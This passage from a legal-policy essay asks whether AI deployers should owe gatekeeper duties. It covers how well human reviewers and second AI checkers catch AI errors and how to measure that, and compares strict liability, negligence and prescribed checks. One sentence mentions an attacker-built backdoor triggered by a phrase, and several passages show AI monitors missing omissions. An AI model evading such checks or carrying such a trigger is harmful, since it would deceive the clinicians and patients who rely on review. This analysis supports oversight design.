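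| Deployer | Do ordinary penalties fall short? | Are its own incentives too weak? | Can it stop the harm reliably? | Can it find errors at reasonable cost? | Role that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital with a diagnostic tool | Partly: patients rarely learn what caused a miss | Partly: it also wants speed | Yes | Probably, with its own specialists | Chaperone |
| Airline with a customer chatbot | No, if remedies are large enough | Only for errors in its favour | Yes | Yes: it wrote the rules | Bouncer |
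| Employer with a screening tool | Yes: applicants see only a rejection | Yes | Yes | Patterns yes, single errors no | Chaperone, working from statistics |
| Small shop with a general assistant | Yes, but it could not pay under a new duty either | No | No: customers can ask elsewhere | No | Bouncer, for safety questions |

The employer comes closest to passing every test. The airline has little need of a special duty, because its real counterpart was held liable in court under ordinary law. These conclusions depend on the facts of each example. A chain of 500 shops with a legal department would be more like the airline, and a village doctor using the same X-ray software would be less like the hospital.

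The shop should still have some legal responsibility. Hu applied Kraakman's criteria to an even less likely gatekeeper, the private individual who hands over personal data that someone else then misuses. Hu concluded that the individual should have a limited duty to take reasonable measures, which arises only when they know facts that make misuse highly likely. Hu would also presume that a recipient is high-risk unless it declares that it does not normally pass data on, or that it has sufficient grounds to trust those it passes data to.

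Similarly, the shop could rely on the assistant for the kinds of question the vendor declares it fit to answer, and would be liable if it used the assistant for other kinds or ignored a mistake it knew about. Laidlaw (2010) makes the same point about scale in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, with an invented "John Smith" who blogs about family outings and should not have the same responsibilities as the BBC's discussion forums.

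### Where the analogy strains

A dishonest client's concealment makes a classical gatekeeper's work harder, but an auditor can use the client's motives to decide where to look, for instance at sales booked just before year-end. A language model's errors have no motive behind them, so they can appear anywhere in a reply, including the most routine part.

The difference in who profits matters more. Kraakman wrote about people who are "not the primary authors or beneficiaries" of the misconduct, and Laidlaw likewise notes that gatekeepers usually do not benefit from what they could prevent. They are useful because they have little stake in the misconduct. An auditor, for example, earns a fee, while the proceeds of a fraud go to the client. The employer with the screening tool chose the tool, set its criteria and keeps everything it saves on recruiters. Read strictly, Kraakman's definition excludes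 the employer, which is closer to a principal, the legal term for someone who has others act on their behalf.

Some would call a deployer's duty ordinary enterprise liability, under which a business pays for harm done in the course of its activities. According to Kraakman's survey of that field, holding the principal liable makes most sense when the agent cannot pay and the principal can monitor or control what the agent does. This reasoning suits AI fairly well, because software can never pay and the deployer decides what it may do.

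Kraakman adds that strict liability limits the amount of risky work even where the principal cannot control its agents. Gatekeeper theory has no similar argument. It supports holding the hospital liable for errors it could have caught, while enterprise liability can support holding it liable for all errors, including those no careful reviewer would have noticed.

Neither theory covers every case. Vicarious liability usually needs a careless employee, and software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so courts need a substitute for the missing fault. The Air Canada tribunal, for example, relied on an inference from the wrong answer itself. The argument about risky work also applies poorly to public bodies. Kraakman reports that it is uncertain how paying for accidents changes the amount that a city or a non-profit does, since it is not subject to market pressure. For a public hospital, a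 duty to take specified care may therefore make more sense than liability for every error.

Gatekeeper theory is most useful when the tool comes from someone else and the deployer cannot see inside it. Older definitions of a gatekeeper centre on misbehaviour by third parties, which suits the internet badly, so Laidlaw would look instead at who controls the flow and content of information. Laidlaw was mainly concerned with democratic debate, but the idea transfers easily to these cases. On that view, the clinic owes a duty because it decides what reaches the patient, whether or not anyone misbehaved.

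Langenbucher uses the term "AI-gatekeepers" for the auditors, law firms and accredited bodies that check whether companies comply with AI rules, not for deployers. Langenbucher opposes strict liability for these certifiers because the standards are unsettled, new firms have no reputation to lose, and the public expects a certificate to cover more than it does. Only the objection about standards applies readily to deployers, and it is serious for the employer, whose tool has to be "fair", but trivial for the airline, whose refund rule is written down.

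### Going round the deployer

Part of Zittrain's history describes how gatekeeping stopped working. Early online services carried, hosted or indexed what users posted, so the law could require them to remove it. Peer-to-peer programs let users exchange files directly, often with no central service for a court to shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to the software's developers. Hu describes another way around gatekeepers, in which a person who wants to misuse data finds people who are less careful with it.

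AI outputs differ in one helpful respect, because the software does not move to a more lenient hospital after the first one switches it off. The people who want the output may well go elsewhere, but whether they can get it depends on the kind of output. An applicant rejected by a screening tool cannot bypass the employer, so the employer's control is effective. A patient who wants medical advice can turn to a general chatbot in a minute, and so can staff. A nurse whose clinic switches off the assistant might paste the message into a chatbot on a personal phone.

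A small calculation shows when this defeats the purpose. Let *e* be the share of drug questions that the clinic's assistant gets wrong even after review, *g* the share that a general chatbot gets wrong, and *b* the share of patients who turn to the chatbot when the clinic refuses to answer. A refusal then prevents, per question,

e − b × g

wrong answers, which is more than zero only if b is smaller than e ÷ g. Say the clinic is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the chatbot, which cannot see the patient's record, 8 percent. If 40 percent of patients go to the chatbot, refusing 100 questions prevents 1.8 wrong answers instead of 5. If 70 percent go, it causes 0.6 extra. The break-even point is 62.5 percent.

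The formula applies to refusals, but a deployer can often do better by correcting the output. An underwriter who finds a lie in a client's documents needs the client's agreement to correct it and can otherwise only walk away, whereas the nurse can rewrite the draft directly. A patient who gets a correct answer has no reason to go elsewhere, so the risk of bypass is a reason to make deployers chaperones, who correct outputs, wherever they have the skill, and to reserve the role of bouncer, who can only refuse, for cases like the gift shop. Even the gift shop can make a refusal more useful by telling the customer to call a poisons helpline.

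### The case for deployers and the case for leaving the law alone

The best argument for giving deployers the duty is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and the deployer knows the setting. A clinic knows that a mistake about a patient's blood thinner could kill her, and it can route drug questions to a pharmacist while letting appointment reminders go out unreviewed. If it finds an error in a reply it has already sent, it can call her, whereas the company that trained the model doesn't know she exists. The patient also knows to complain to the clinic.

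The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the economic version of this case in a commentary on the FAIRR Act, a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable for securities violations committed with their tools unless they took reasonable preventive steps. It argues that a brokerage using a generic model is far more likely than the model's developer to be the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because the brokerage knows securities law and has a compliance team. It makes a similar argument about individual users, because advice about one known activity usually costs less than a programme to prevent every possible violation.

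The argument about brokerages is persuasive, but the one about individuals doesn't account for how many of them there are. If 10,000 shops each spend 50 dollars a year checking what their assistants say about poisonous plants, the total is 500,000 dollars a year, and a single filter at the developer might cost much less. The commentary's case against liability for developers also doesn't by itself justify a new duty on deployers.

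In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) argues that no special duty is necessary. The law already forbids discrimination, unfair trading and negligence, and someone who loses a job because of race is equally wronged whether a prejudiced manager or a flawed program caused it. Lyons argues that special rules for AI would make organisations reluctant to use it, above all in hiring, lending and healthcare, where a well-tested system might be less biased than the people it replaces. Small firms and charities often could not afford the testing and lawyers that large companies could. Lyons prefers the approach of Utah, which requires some disclosure and does not let companies use the excuse that the AI did it, and of Massachusetts, whose attorney general explained how existing statutes apply to AI.

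Colorado's 2024 act was one of the main targets of Lyons's argument, which still applies now that the act has been replaced. The argument seems right in the airline's case, since a special duty would mostly have added paperwork.

The argument is weaker for the employer. The harm to one applicant may be the same whether a manager or a tool causes it, but a lawyer can question a manager under oath about a decision, and a manager's prejudice affects only that manager's own hiring decisions. Several employers may buy the same screening tool, which can then reject the same person everywhere for the same bad reason without any of them noticing. Existing law gives that person a claim but little chance of discovering it. Lyons answers that if the law protects some class of people too poorly, the law is at fault, not the tool. That is fair, and it suggests a duty that does not mention AI. A statute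 could require any large employer to record and compare its selection rates, however it sorts applicants.

Tort law might also adapt without legislation. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes that courts develop negligence step by step for foundation models, the large general models on which others build. Courts would recognise a duty of care for economic or emotional injury when a model's behaviour is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. They would also borrow the "malfunction doctrine" from product liability, which lets an injured person rely on how a product failed without pinpointing the defect. That would help a patient who cannot show what went wrong inside the hospital's software. But this approach depends on someone bringing a case, and the rejected applicant does not know there are grounds for one.

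Tuch puts the burden of proof on those who want the new duty. They must show that gatekeeper liability, combined with the liability of individuals and firms, deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives, which Tuch considers very hard to do. Tuch's example is a proposal to give gatekeepers immunity in exchange for reporting suspicions about their clients to a regulator. If courts read the immunity narrowly, an underwriter that reports a suspicion has admitted to seeing a warning sign, and may have to investigate more thoroughly to escape liability. If courts read it broadly, the underwriter can report the suspicion and stop investigating.

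Article 26 of the EU AI Act can require a hospital to tell a vendor that the vendor's software may be missing tumours. That report could become a patient's best evidence that the hospital knew about the risk, so a statute that requires such reports also has to settle whether patients can use them in court.

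## Measuring whether deployers can catch AI errors

Most organisations rely on people to find errors in their AI systems' outputs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 74 percent of the 86 AI systems in live use that Pan and colleagues surveyed relied mainly on human evaluation. Even if a clinic truthfully tells a regulator that a nurse reads every AI draft, the regulator won't know how many of the wrong drafts she stops.

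The regulator needs to know the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the deployer's checks catch. It can't infer this rate from complaints, because a patient who gets a wrong answer may never find out. It can't infer it from a count of corrections either, because if the nurse corrected 120 drafts last year, she may have caught nearly every wrong one or one in ten.

### Planting known errors

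A deployer can estimate how many AI errors its reviewer catches by planting errors and counting how many she stops. For example, a pharmacist could write 100 replies to invented patients, each with a mistake of the kind the AI assistant makes, and add them to the reviewing nurse's queue over several months. The software holds back any planted reply she approves, so none is sent. If she stops 60, her estimated detection rate is 60 percent.

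The clinic also has to count the good replies the nurse blocks, since a nurse who rejected everything would catch 100 percent of the errors. A second expert reviews the blocked replies and identifies the ones that were fine.

The result is only an estimate. With n planted errors and a detection rate of d, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about

2 × √(d × (1 − d) ÷ n)

If a deployer catches 60 of 100 planted errors, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points either way, and halving it takes 400 planted errors. If a law set a minimum catch rate of 60 percent and accepted tests with 100 planted errors, regulators could not reliably tell a clinic that catches 55 percent of errors from one that catches 65 percent.

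Once the clinic knows what share of wrong replies the nurse catches, it can work out, without finding the ones she missed, how many reached patients. If she catches 60 percent and stopped 120 replies that really were wrong, there were 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200 wrong replies, and 80 reached patients.

Suppose a nurse checks all 10,000 replies an AI assistant writes in a year. Two percent of the replies are wrong, and she blocks some of those along with 5 percent of the good ones. The vendor then improves the assistant until only 0.2 percent of its replies are wrong, while the nurse performs as before. At 5 dollars a check, checking costs 50,000 dollars a year both before and after the improvement.

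| | 2 percent wrong | 0.2 percent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong replies stopped | 120 | 12 |
| Wrong replies sent | 80 | 8 |
| Good replies blocked | 490 | 499 |
| Blocked replies that were really wrong | 120 of 610, about one in five | 12 of 511, about one in 43 |
| Checking cost per wrong reply stopped | about 417 dollars | about 4,167 dollars |

Patients now receive a tenth as many wrong replies, but the nurse did not cause the improvement. Her record looks much worse because almost every reply she blocks is fine, and she will probably notice. Whether 4,167 dollars is too much to pay for one caught error depends on the harm the error would have done. That calculation belongs with the question of how to divide liability between deployers and developers. The five-dollar cost of a review may also be too low. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When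 Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 patient conversations, that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply.

Auditing a random sample of sent replies seems simpler than planting errors, but it needs a large sample. In the first column, 80 of the 9,390 replies sent were wrong, so an audit of 500 would find about four errors. In the second column, an audit of 500 would find no errors about two times in three. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that, to be 95 percent confident an error rate is below some figure, an auditor needs an error-free sample of about 3 divided by that figure. Showing with that confidence that an assistant is wrong less than 0.2 percent of the time therefore takes about 1,500 replies with no errors.

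Audits do have the advantage of picking up kinds of error nobody thought to plant. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-written visit notes for invented content, omissions, accidental inclusions and bias, and graded each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. A clinic should grade its planted errors the same way, because missing a dangerous drug interaction is worse than missing a misspelt street name.

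### Why the rate does not stay put

The table assumes that the nurse catches 60 percent of errors whether they are common or rare, but she would probably catch a smaller share of them when they are rare. People miss more of what they are looking for when they seldom see it. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have documented it in radiology and airport baggage screening.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, went back to an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only 10 percent of the pictures showed cancerous cells, the average student missed 51 percent of them, even though the students knew the proportion in advance. Majority votes among seven students did worse, because the average voter was more likely than not to be wrong about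 a cancerous cell. If the nurse's detection rate fell to 40 percent once errors became rare, 12 wrong replies would get through instead of 8, and each caught error would cost 6,250 dollars. She would probably also block fewer good replies, since false alarms fall when errors are rare.

This makes the test harder to design. In a queue with only 20 real errors, planting 100 more makes errors six times as common as usual, so the nurse may do better during the test than in normal work. Epping and colleagues showed the mechanism in a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users label medical images for small prizes. Participants got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. In the other images, the share of cancerous cells stayed at 20 percent. When the researchers raised the share in the feedback images from 20 to 50 percent, participants missed fewer cancerous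 cells in the other images too, and raised more false alarms.

So planting errors changes the performance it measures. A clinic that wants to know how well its nurse catches errors on a normal day should plant few of them over a long period. If it wants her to catch more, it can plant many, but she will also hold up more good replies.

The difficulty of the planted errors matters just as much. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI review tools on ten psychology papers with 100 planted errors. The first set of errors was too basic to show differences between the models, and it took several rounds to produce subtler ones, often by deleting a sentence whose absence a careful reader would notice. A deployer that writes its own test has an obvious reason to stop after the first round, when the errors are still easy to catch.

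Measuring detection also requires deciding what counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. AI models proposed possible errors and other models tried to refute them. Changing only the instructions for the second step raised the share of proposed errors that survived from 9.3 to 79 percent. A statute that sets a minimum detection rate therefore has to specify who decides which outputs are errors.

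### Physicians with wrong advice

Several recent experiments used planted errors to study automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the unmodified suggestions, and the other half got suggestions into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

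Physicians given unmodified AI suggestions scored an average of 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose suggestions contained errors in half the cases. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases and the second group's in 76.1 percent. NEJM Clinician notes that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted the AI. If the flawed cases account for the whole 14.4-point gap in first-choice diagnoses, the gap in those cases was about 29 points.

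The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. It found that wrong AI advice lowered participants' accuracy below their own baseline.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined what leads physicians to defer to AI. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

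In 48 cases the physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them (65 percent). Physicians kept their answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so some may have read a source generously because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. Even so, the result is worrying for anyone who sees citations as a safeguard, since a source that only seems to support a wrong answer can make the error harder to catch.

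It also shows why the law should not rely on a detection rate alone. These physicians accepted about a third of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but still gave patients better answers than they would have alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives reason to doubt the hospital with the X-ray software as a gatekeeper, even though a radiologist reads every image. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, even very experienced readers gave the right rating only 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent when it was right. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 19.8 and 79.7 percent. The suggestions were simulated and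 wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the figures do not carry over directly to a real tool.

The problem looks milder in other settings, partly because of how the researchers counted. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports automation bias of about 7 percent among pathology experts, who abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, while a detection rate would divide by only those in which it was wrong. Time pressure did not change how often the experts made this kind of mistake, but it made the mistakes larger.

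*A large language model for complex cardiology care* is more encouraging. General cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented content) in 6.5 percent of a medical model's responses. The cardiologists usually spotted these hallucinations, and those working with the model made fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5 percent comes from the cardiologists' own reports, it excludes any hallucinations that none of them noticed.

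*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) also provides evidence from ordinary use for patient messages like the clinic's. It used an automated checker to compare errors in 1,570 drafts that clinicians had either used or discarded. Used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each and discarded ones 0.69. The 132 used drafts contained 36 errors, compared with about 86 expected if clinicians had chosen at random. Clinicians' choices therefore filtered out some errors, though they may have discarded many drafts for other reasons. A few subtle faults, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts.

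### Programmers and silent defects

Reviewers of AI-written code face a similar problem, but the result is easier to score because a program either meets its requirements or fails them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions had warned all participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

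Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's signed statement that an output is correct is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked it properly.

The share of defects that participants fixed ranged from 8 percent in the hardest task to 75 percent in the easiest. Self-described beginners fixed 17 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no difference. If a duty requires "human review" without specifying the reviewer's competence in the subject, reviewers could fix most defects or only a few.

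Some patterns in the study might help a deployer. Participants who fixed the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. A review time far too short for the length of the output would still be a warning sign that is easy to check. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their first results, which could reflect feedback, practice or both. Participants also seemed more alert just after the agent had failed visibly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between.

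Working programmers also miss security weaknesses in AI-written code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined code changes that AI agents proposed to software projects, and found that reviewers had accepted changes containing weaknesses that an automatic scanner detects. The accepted changes from OpenAI's Codex included 29 instances of path traversal, a flaw that can let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The scanner found no weaknesses in the rejected ones.

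A lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted contract is probably more like these programmers than like the physicians, since a bad clause can read well and cause no trouble until a dispute years later. Invented citations in court filings are much easier to check.

The idea that better AI makes for worse reviewers goes back to Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 CVs with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI checked it less, because checking seemed less likely to be worth the effort. Lijo has since tested a related prediction on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short business briefs with the companies' official filings. When Lijo told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none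 when it knew the true rate. This was one model with stated costs for checking, so it is not direct evidence about people. It does suggest that deployers should give reviewers an error rate measured on the deployer's own work, because a vendor's figure may be too low.

### Errors that one output can reveal

In nearly all these experiments, a careful person could have found the error in the output itself. Other errors can be found only by comparing many outputs, and there are some that no one on the deployer's premises can detect. The deployer's legal duty has to treat these three kinds of error differently.

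A false citation is the simplest example of an error visible in one output, but the reviewer still needs something to check the output against, such as a law database, the airline's fare rules or the patient's medication list. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with bugs that violate only the conventions of a trade, such as an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days instead of counting the actual days. AI reviewers caught between 0 and 100 percent of these bugs, depending on the model and on whether the code contained clues to the error. A useful rule for the clinic would therefore require the nurse to have the medication list on her screen.

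Omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, but it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to see.

#### Second models and scanners

A deployer can have a second AI model check the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for a human and an AI working side by side, where harm gets through only if both miss it. If the nurse and a second model each catch 60 percent of wrong replies, and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent. Of the 200 wrong replies in the example, 32 escape instead of 80. But the second check also blocks more good replies. If the model wrongly blocks 5 percent of them, independently of the nurse, the number of good replies blocked rises from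 490 to about 956, and only about one in seven blocked replies is wrong.

The benefit of combining systems depends on their misses being unrelated, and in practice they overlap. In Litvak's test, the best single system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. If the misses of the eleven systems Litvak lists had been unrelated, even one error would have been very unlikely to escape them all. Seven did, and all seven were omissions.

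Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this weakness with 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one intact note and one containing a single error. Eight designs of AI checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the notes apart when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the instructions and letting several checkers vote did not help much.

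Listing every fact established in the consultation and then looking for each one in the note did help, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version caught 24.6 percent of them and raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of intact notes, and another caught 36.9 percent with 6.2 percent false alarms. People may complement the machines here, since Fox and colleagues mention a separate study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught planted omissions about as often as factual errors.

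Vendors of checking tools often advertise the share of their alerts that are genuine, but the table shows why that share can change from one setting to another. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI research papers. The checker caught 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes, the same rate as the nurse in the example, yet 83 percent of its alerts were genuine, compared with one in five of hers. The main reason is probably that the papers contained so many mistakes, with an average of more than four confirmed in each. If the same tool checked a patient-message assistant that is wrong once in 500 replies, a far larger share of its alerts would be false.

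A deployer can also have people review only some outputs. This works if the system can identify which of its outputs are doubtful, and accuracy alone does not show whether it can. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. Reaching the same reliability required people to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Changes to the review itself can help too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which examines whether AI security auditors rely too much on other software, summarises the research on over-reliance in people. Showing an explanation can make people trust a wrong answer more, unless checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's suggestion reduces over-reliance. The radiologist can do this by reading the image first, but the nurse would have to write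 her own reply to every message, which is the work the clinic bought the assistant to spare her.

### Errors that only show in the records

To detect bias in hiring, an employer has to compare pass rates across many applicants, because bias does not show in any one rejection. Suppose a screening tool passes 20 percent of men and 15 percent of women. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. With 1,000 of each, it would do so about one time in 300.

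For this comparison, the employer has to log the tool's recommendation, the recruiter's decision and each applicant's group, which many applicants will not want to disclose. A gap in pass rates does not prove bias, because the groups may differ in experience or qualifications. The employer can test for bias more directly by planting pairs of applications that are identical except for, say, a man's or a woman's name. This is the same method as the nurse's test, with a difference in treatment as the planted error.

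A firm that hires ten people a year will never have enough applicants to detect a gap of five points, however diligent it is. The vendor could detect it by pooling the logs of all its customers, and so could a regulator with access to those logs. If a law required each small employer to audit its own tool, most audits would find nothing, and that result could be worse than no audit if the employer took it as proof that the tool was fair.

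### Errors that nobody on site can see

Suppose the clinic also uses software that estimates each patient's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years. Because of a fault in its training data, it reports 8 percent for a group of patients whose real risk is 16 percent. A doctor cannot detect this error from any one patient, because either outcome, a heart attack or none, is compatible with both numbers. Among 300 such patients, about 48 would have heart attacks in ten years instead of the predicted 24, so the records would eventually show the fault, but only after the harm. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for six months, a period that would have ended long before then.

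Planted errors do not help here, because nobody at the clinic knows what to plant. A second model trained on similar data might well repeat the mistake. The same problems apply to a weakness that an attacker builds into a model so that it appears only when an input contains a certain phrase. Running a fixed set of test cases after every software update would reveal a sudden change in behaviour, but only on the kinds of case the clinic thought to include.

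A legal duty to detect such a flaw would not help the clinic find it. If the statute required human review, the clinic would be paying doctors to approve a number they cannot judge. If it required reasonable care, a careful clinic would meet the standard and patients would be no safer. Finding the flaw takes either the training data, which the developer has, or results from many clinics over many years, which a health authority could collect.

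The duties that the law can usefully place on the clinic depend on someone else finding the flaw. Once the developer warns that the score is too low for certain patients, the clinic can identify them and call them in, if it recorded which software version scored each patient.

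## Choosing between strict liability, negligence and prescribed checks

If a heart-risk score has a flaw that nobody at the clinic can detect, some patients will be harmed whatever duty the law puts on the clinic, but the law still decides who bears the loss. Strict liability puts the loss on the clinic. Negligence leaves it with the patients if the clinic was careful, and a rule of prescribed checks leaves it with them if the clinic completed every required check. The three rules also require courts to establish different facts, which affects the cost of a lawsuit, how well a deployer can predict the result, and which precautions it has a reason to take.

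### What a court has to find out

Suppose the hospital's X-ray software fails to mark a patient's tumour, and the radiologist misses it too.

Under strict liability, the court decides whether the output was wrong, whether the error left the patient worse off, and by how much, and it can ignore the hospital's conduct. But "wrong" is harder to define for a diagnosis than for an airline's refund rule, because some tumours are too faint for anyone to see on the image. A hospital held liable for missing those tumours would in effect be insuring its patients against cancer. A statute would therefore need a benchmark, such as what a panel of radiologists sees on the same image without knowing the patient's outcome. With that benchmark, strict liability would include a limited negligence test, applied to the output instead of the hospital.

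Under negligence, the court also has to work out which precautions the hospital took, which others it could have taken, what those would have cost and whether they would have caught this tumour. Both sides hire experts. The judge or jury knows that the patient had cancer, so the shadow on the image looks more obvious than it did at the time. A hospital that cannot predict the verdict may order needless scans to protect itself, which is defensive gatekeeping.

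Under prescribed checks, the court only asks whether the hospital performed each step. Lawsuits are short, and the hospital knows in advance what it must do to avoid liability. But the legislature has to write the list before anyone knows how the next version of the software will fail, and hospital staff can perform a step without paying attention, just as a nurse can skim a message and still meet the terms of California's exemption for reviewed messages.

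Some precautions leave no record for a court to examine. Suppose having a second radiologist reread part of each day's scans would cost a hospital 20,000 dollars a year and prevent four harmful misses. Managers could also stop pressing radiologists to work faster, which would cost 30,000 dollars in lost output and prevent two more. If each miss costs a patient 50,000 dollars, both measures are worth taking. A court can see from the records whether there was a second reader, but it will struggle to tell whether managers pressed radiologists to work faster. Under negligence, the hospital hires the second reader but keeps pressing its radiologists, which saves it 30,000 dollars while patients lose 100,000. Under strict liability, the hospital would have to pay that 100,000 itself, so it stops pressing them. Under prescribed checks, it takes whichever precautions are listed.

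This advantage of strict liability depends on patients suing and on the hospital being able to pay, and it disappears for errors that no precaution would catch.

### The underwriter's defence

The three rules can be combined. Section 11 of the US Securities Act, the main precedent for a deployer's duty, makes the company that issues shares or bonds strictly liable for a false registration statement, but lets other defendants escape liability by proving a defence. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* allows a buyer to sue the issuer, its directors, everyone who signed the statement, the accountants for the figures they certified, and every underwriter. The buyer has to show that the statement contained an untrue material fact or was misleading because it left one out, but usually doesn't have to show having read it. Making defendants prove their defence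 helps investors a good deal, because investors don't have the files on an underwriter's investigation.

What the underwriter must prove depends on who vouched for the false passage:

- If no expert vouched for it, the underwriter must show that it made a reasonable investigation, and then believed, on reasonable grounds, that the passage was true.
- If it rests on another expert's authority, as audited accounts do, the underwriter must show only that it did not believe the passage was untrue and had no reasonable ground to.

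In both cases the standard is the care of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". An underwriter normally cannot owe more in damages than the total price of the securities it sold to the public, and it can subtract any loss that it proves had another cause. Contract terms that waive buyers' rights are void. A statute for deployers would need a similar clause, since the Air Canada decision left open whether a company can disclaim its chatbot's answers.

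#### Bowling alleys

*Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp*, the case that gave "reasonable investigation" its meaning, concerned a builder of bowling alleys. McLean (1968) recounts that BarChris's sales grew from about 800,000 dollars in 1956 to more than 9 million in 1960, after automatic pin-setting machines had made bowling popular. The company paid for construction long before its customers paid for the alleys, so it always needed cash. In May 1961 it sold bonds through eight investment banks led by Drexel. But there were soon too many bowling alleys, their operators fell behind on payments, and BarChris filed for bankruptcy in October 1962.

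The lead bank or its lawyers read other companies' prospectuses, BarChris's earlier filings, five years of its minutes and its major contracts. They also met its managers several times and got answers that satisfied them to pertinent questions. McLean, the trial judge, nevertheless held that the underwriters had not made a reasonable investigation, because they made "almost no attempt to verify management's representations". He reasoned that if underwriters could take the managers' word, making them liable would give investors no additional protection. The bankers' honest belief that the managers were truthful did not excuse them. McLean declined to say how much verification is enough and called it a matter of judgement in each case.

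The same opinion describes an auditor who ran a good check and then disregarded its result. BarChris counted part of the price of unfinished alleys as sales, based on its engineers' estimates of how complete each job was. Berardi, the senior accountant on the audit, tested these estimates against the average profit on eleven finished jobs. All but two matched closely. The engineers had estimated those two at 78 and 82 percent complete, but the test gave 57 and 48 percent. Berardi recorded both as finished, although an inspection in January 1961 had found one of them only 75 percent complete. McLean accepted the test method but found no justification for treating the two jobs as finished, which overstated sales by $148,900.

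#### WorldCom and the red flags

WorldCom, a telecommunications company, sold 5 billion dollars of bonds in May 2000 and 11.9 billion in May 2001, which was then the largest public debt offering in American history. Its biggest expense was "line costs", the cost of carrying calls and data. In early 2001, senior managers began hiding some of these costs by booking them as investments, including 771 million dollars in the first quarter. WorldCom went bankrupt in July 2002, and its corrected accounts contained about 76 billion dollars of adjustments.

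Cote (2004), the judge in the investors' lawsuit, described what the banks had done before the two sales in *In Re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*. The only written record for 2000 is a memorandum by the banks' lawyers, covering nine days. It describes one phone call with Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, and lists minutes, public filings and press releases. In 2001 the banks sent written questions, spoke to Sullivan by phone twice and held one call that included the auditor, Arthur Andersen.

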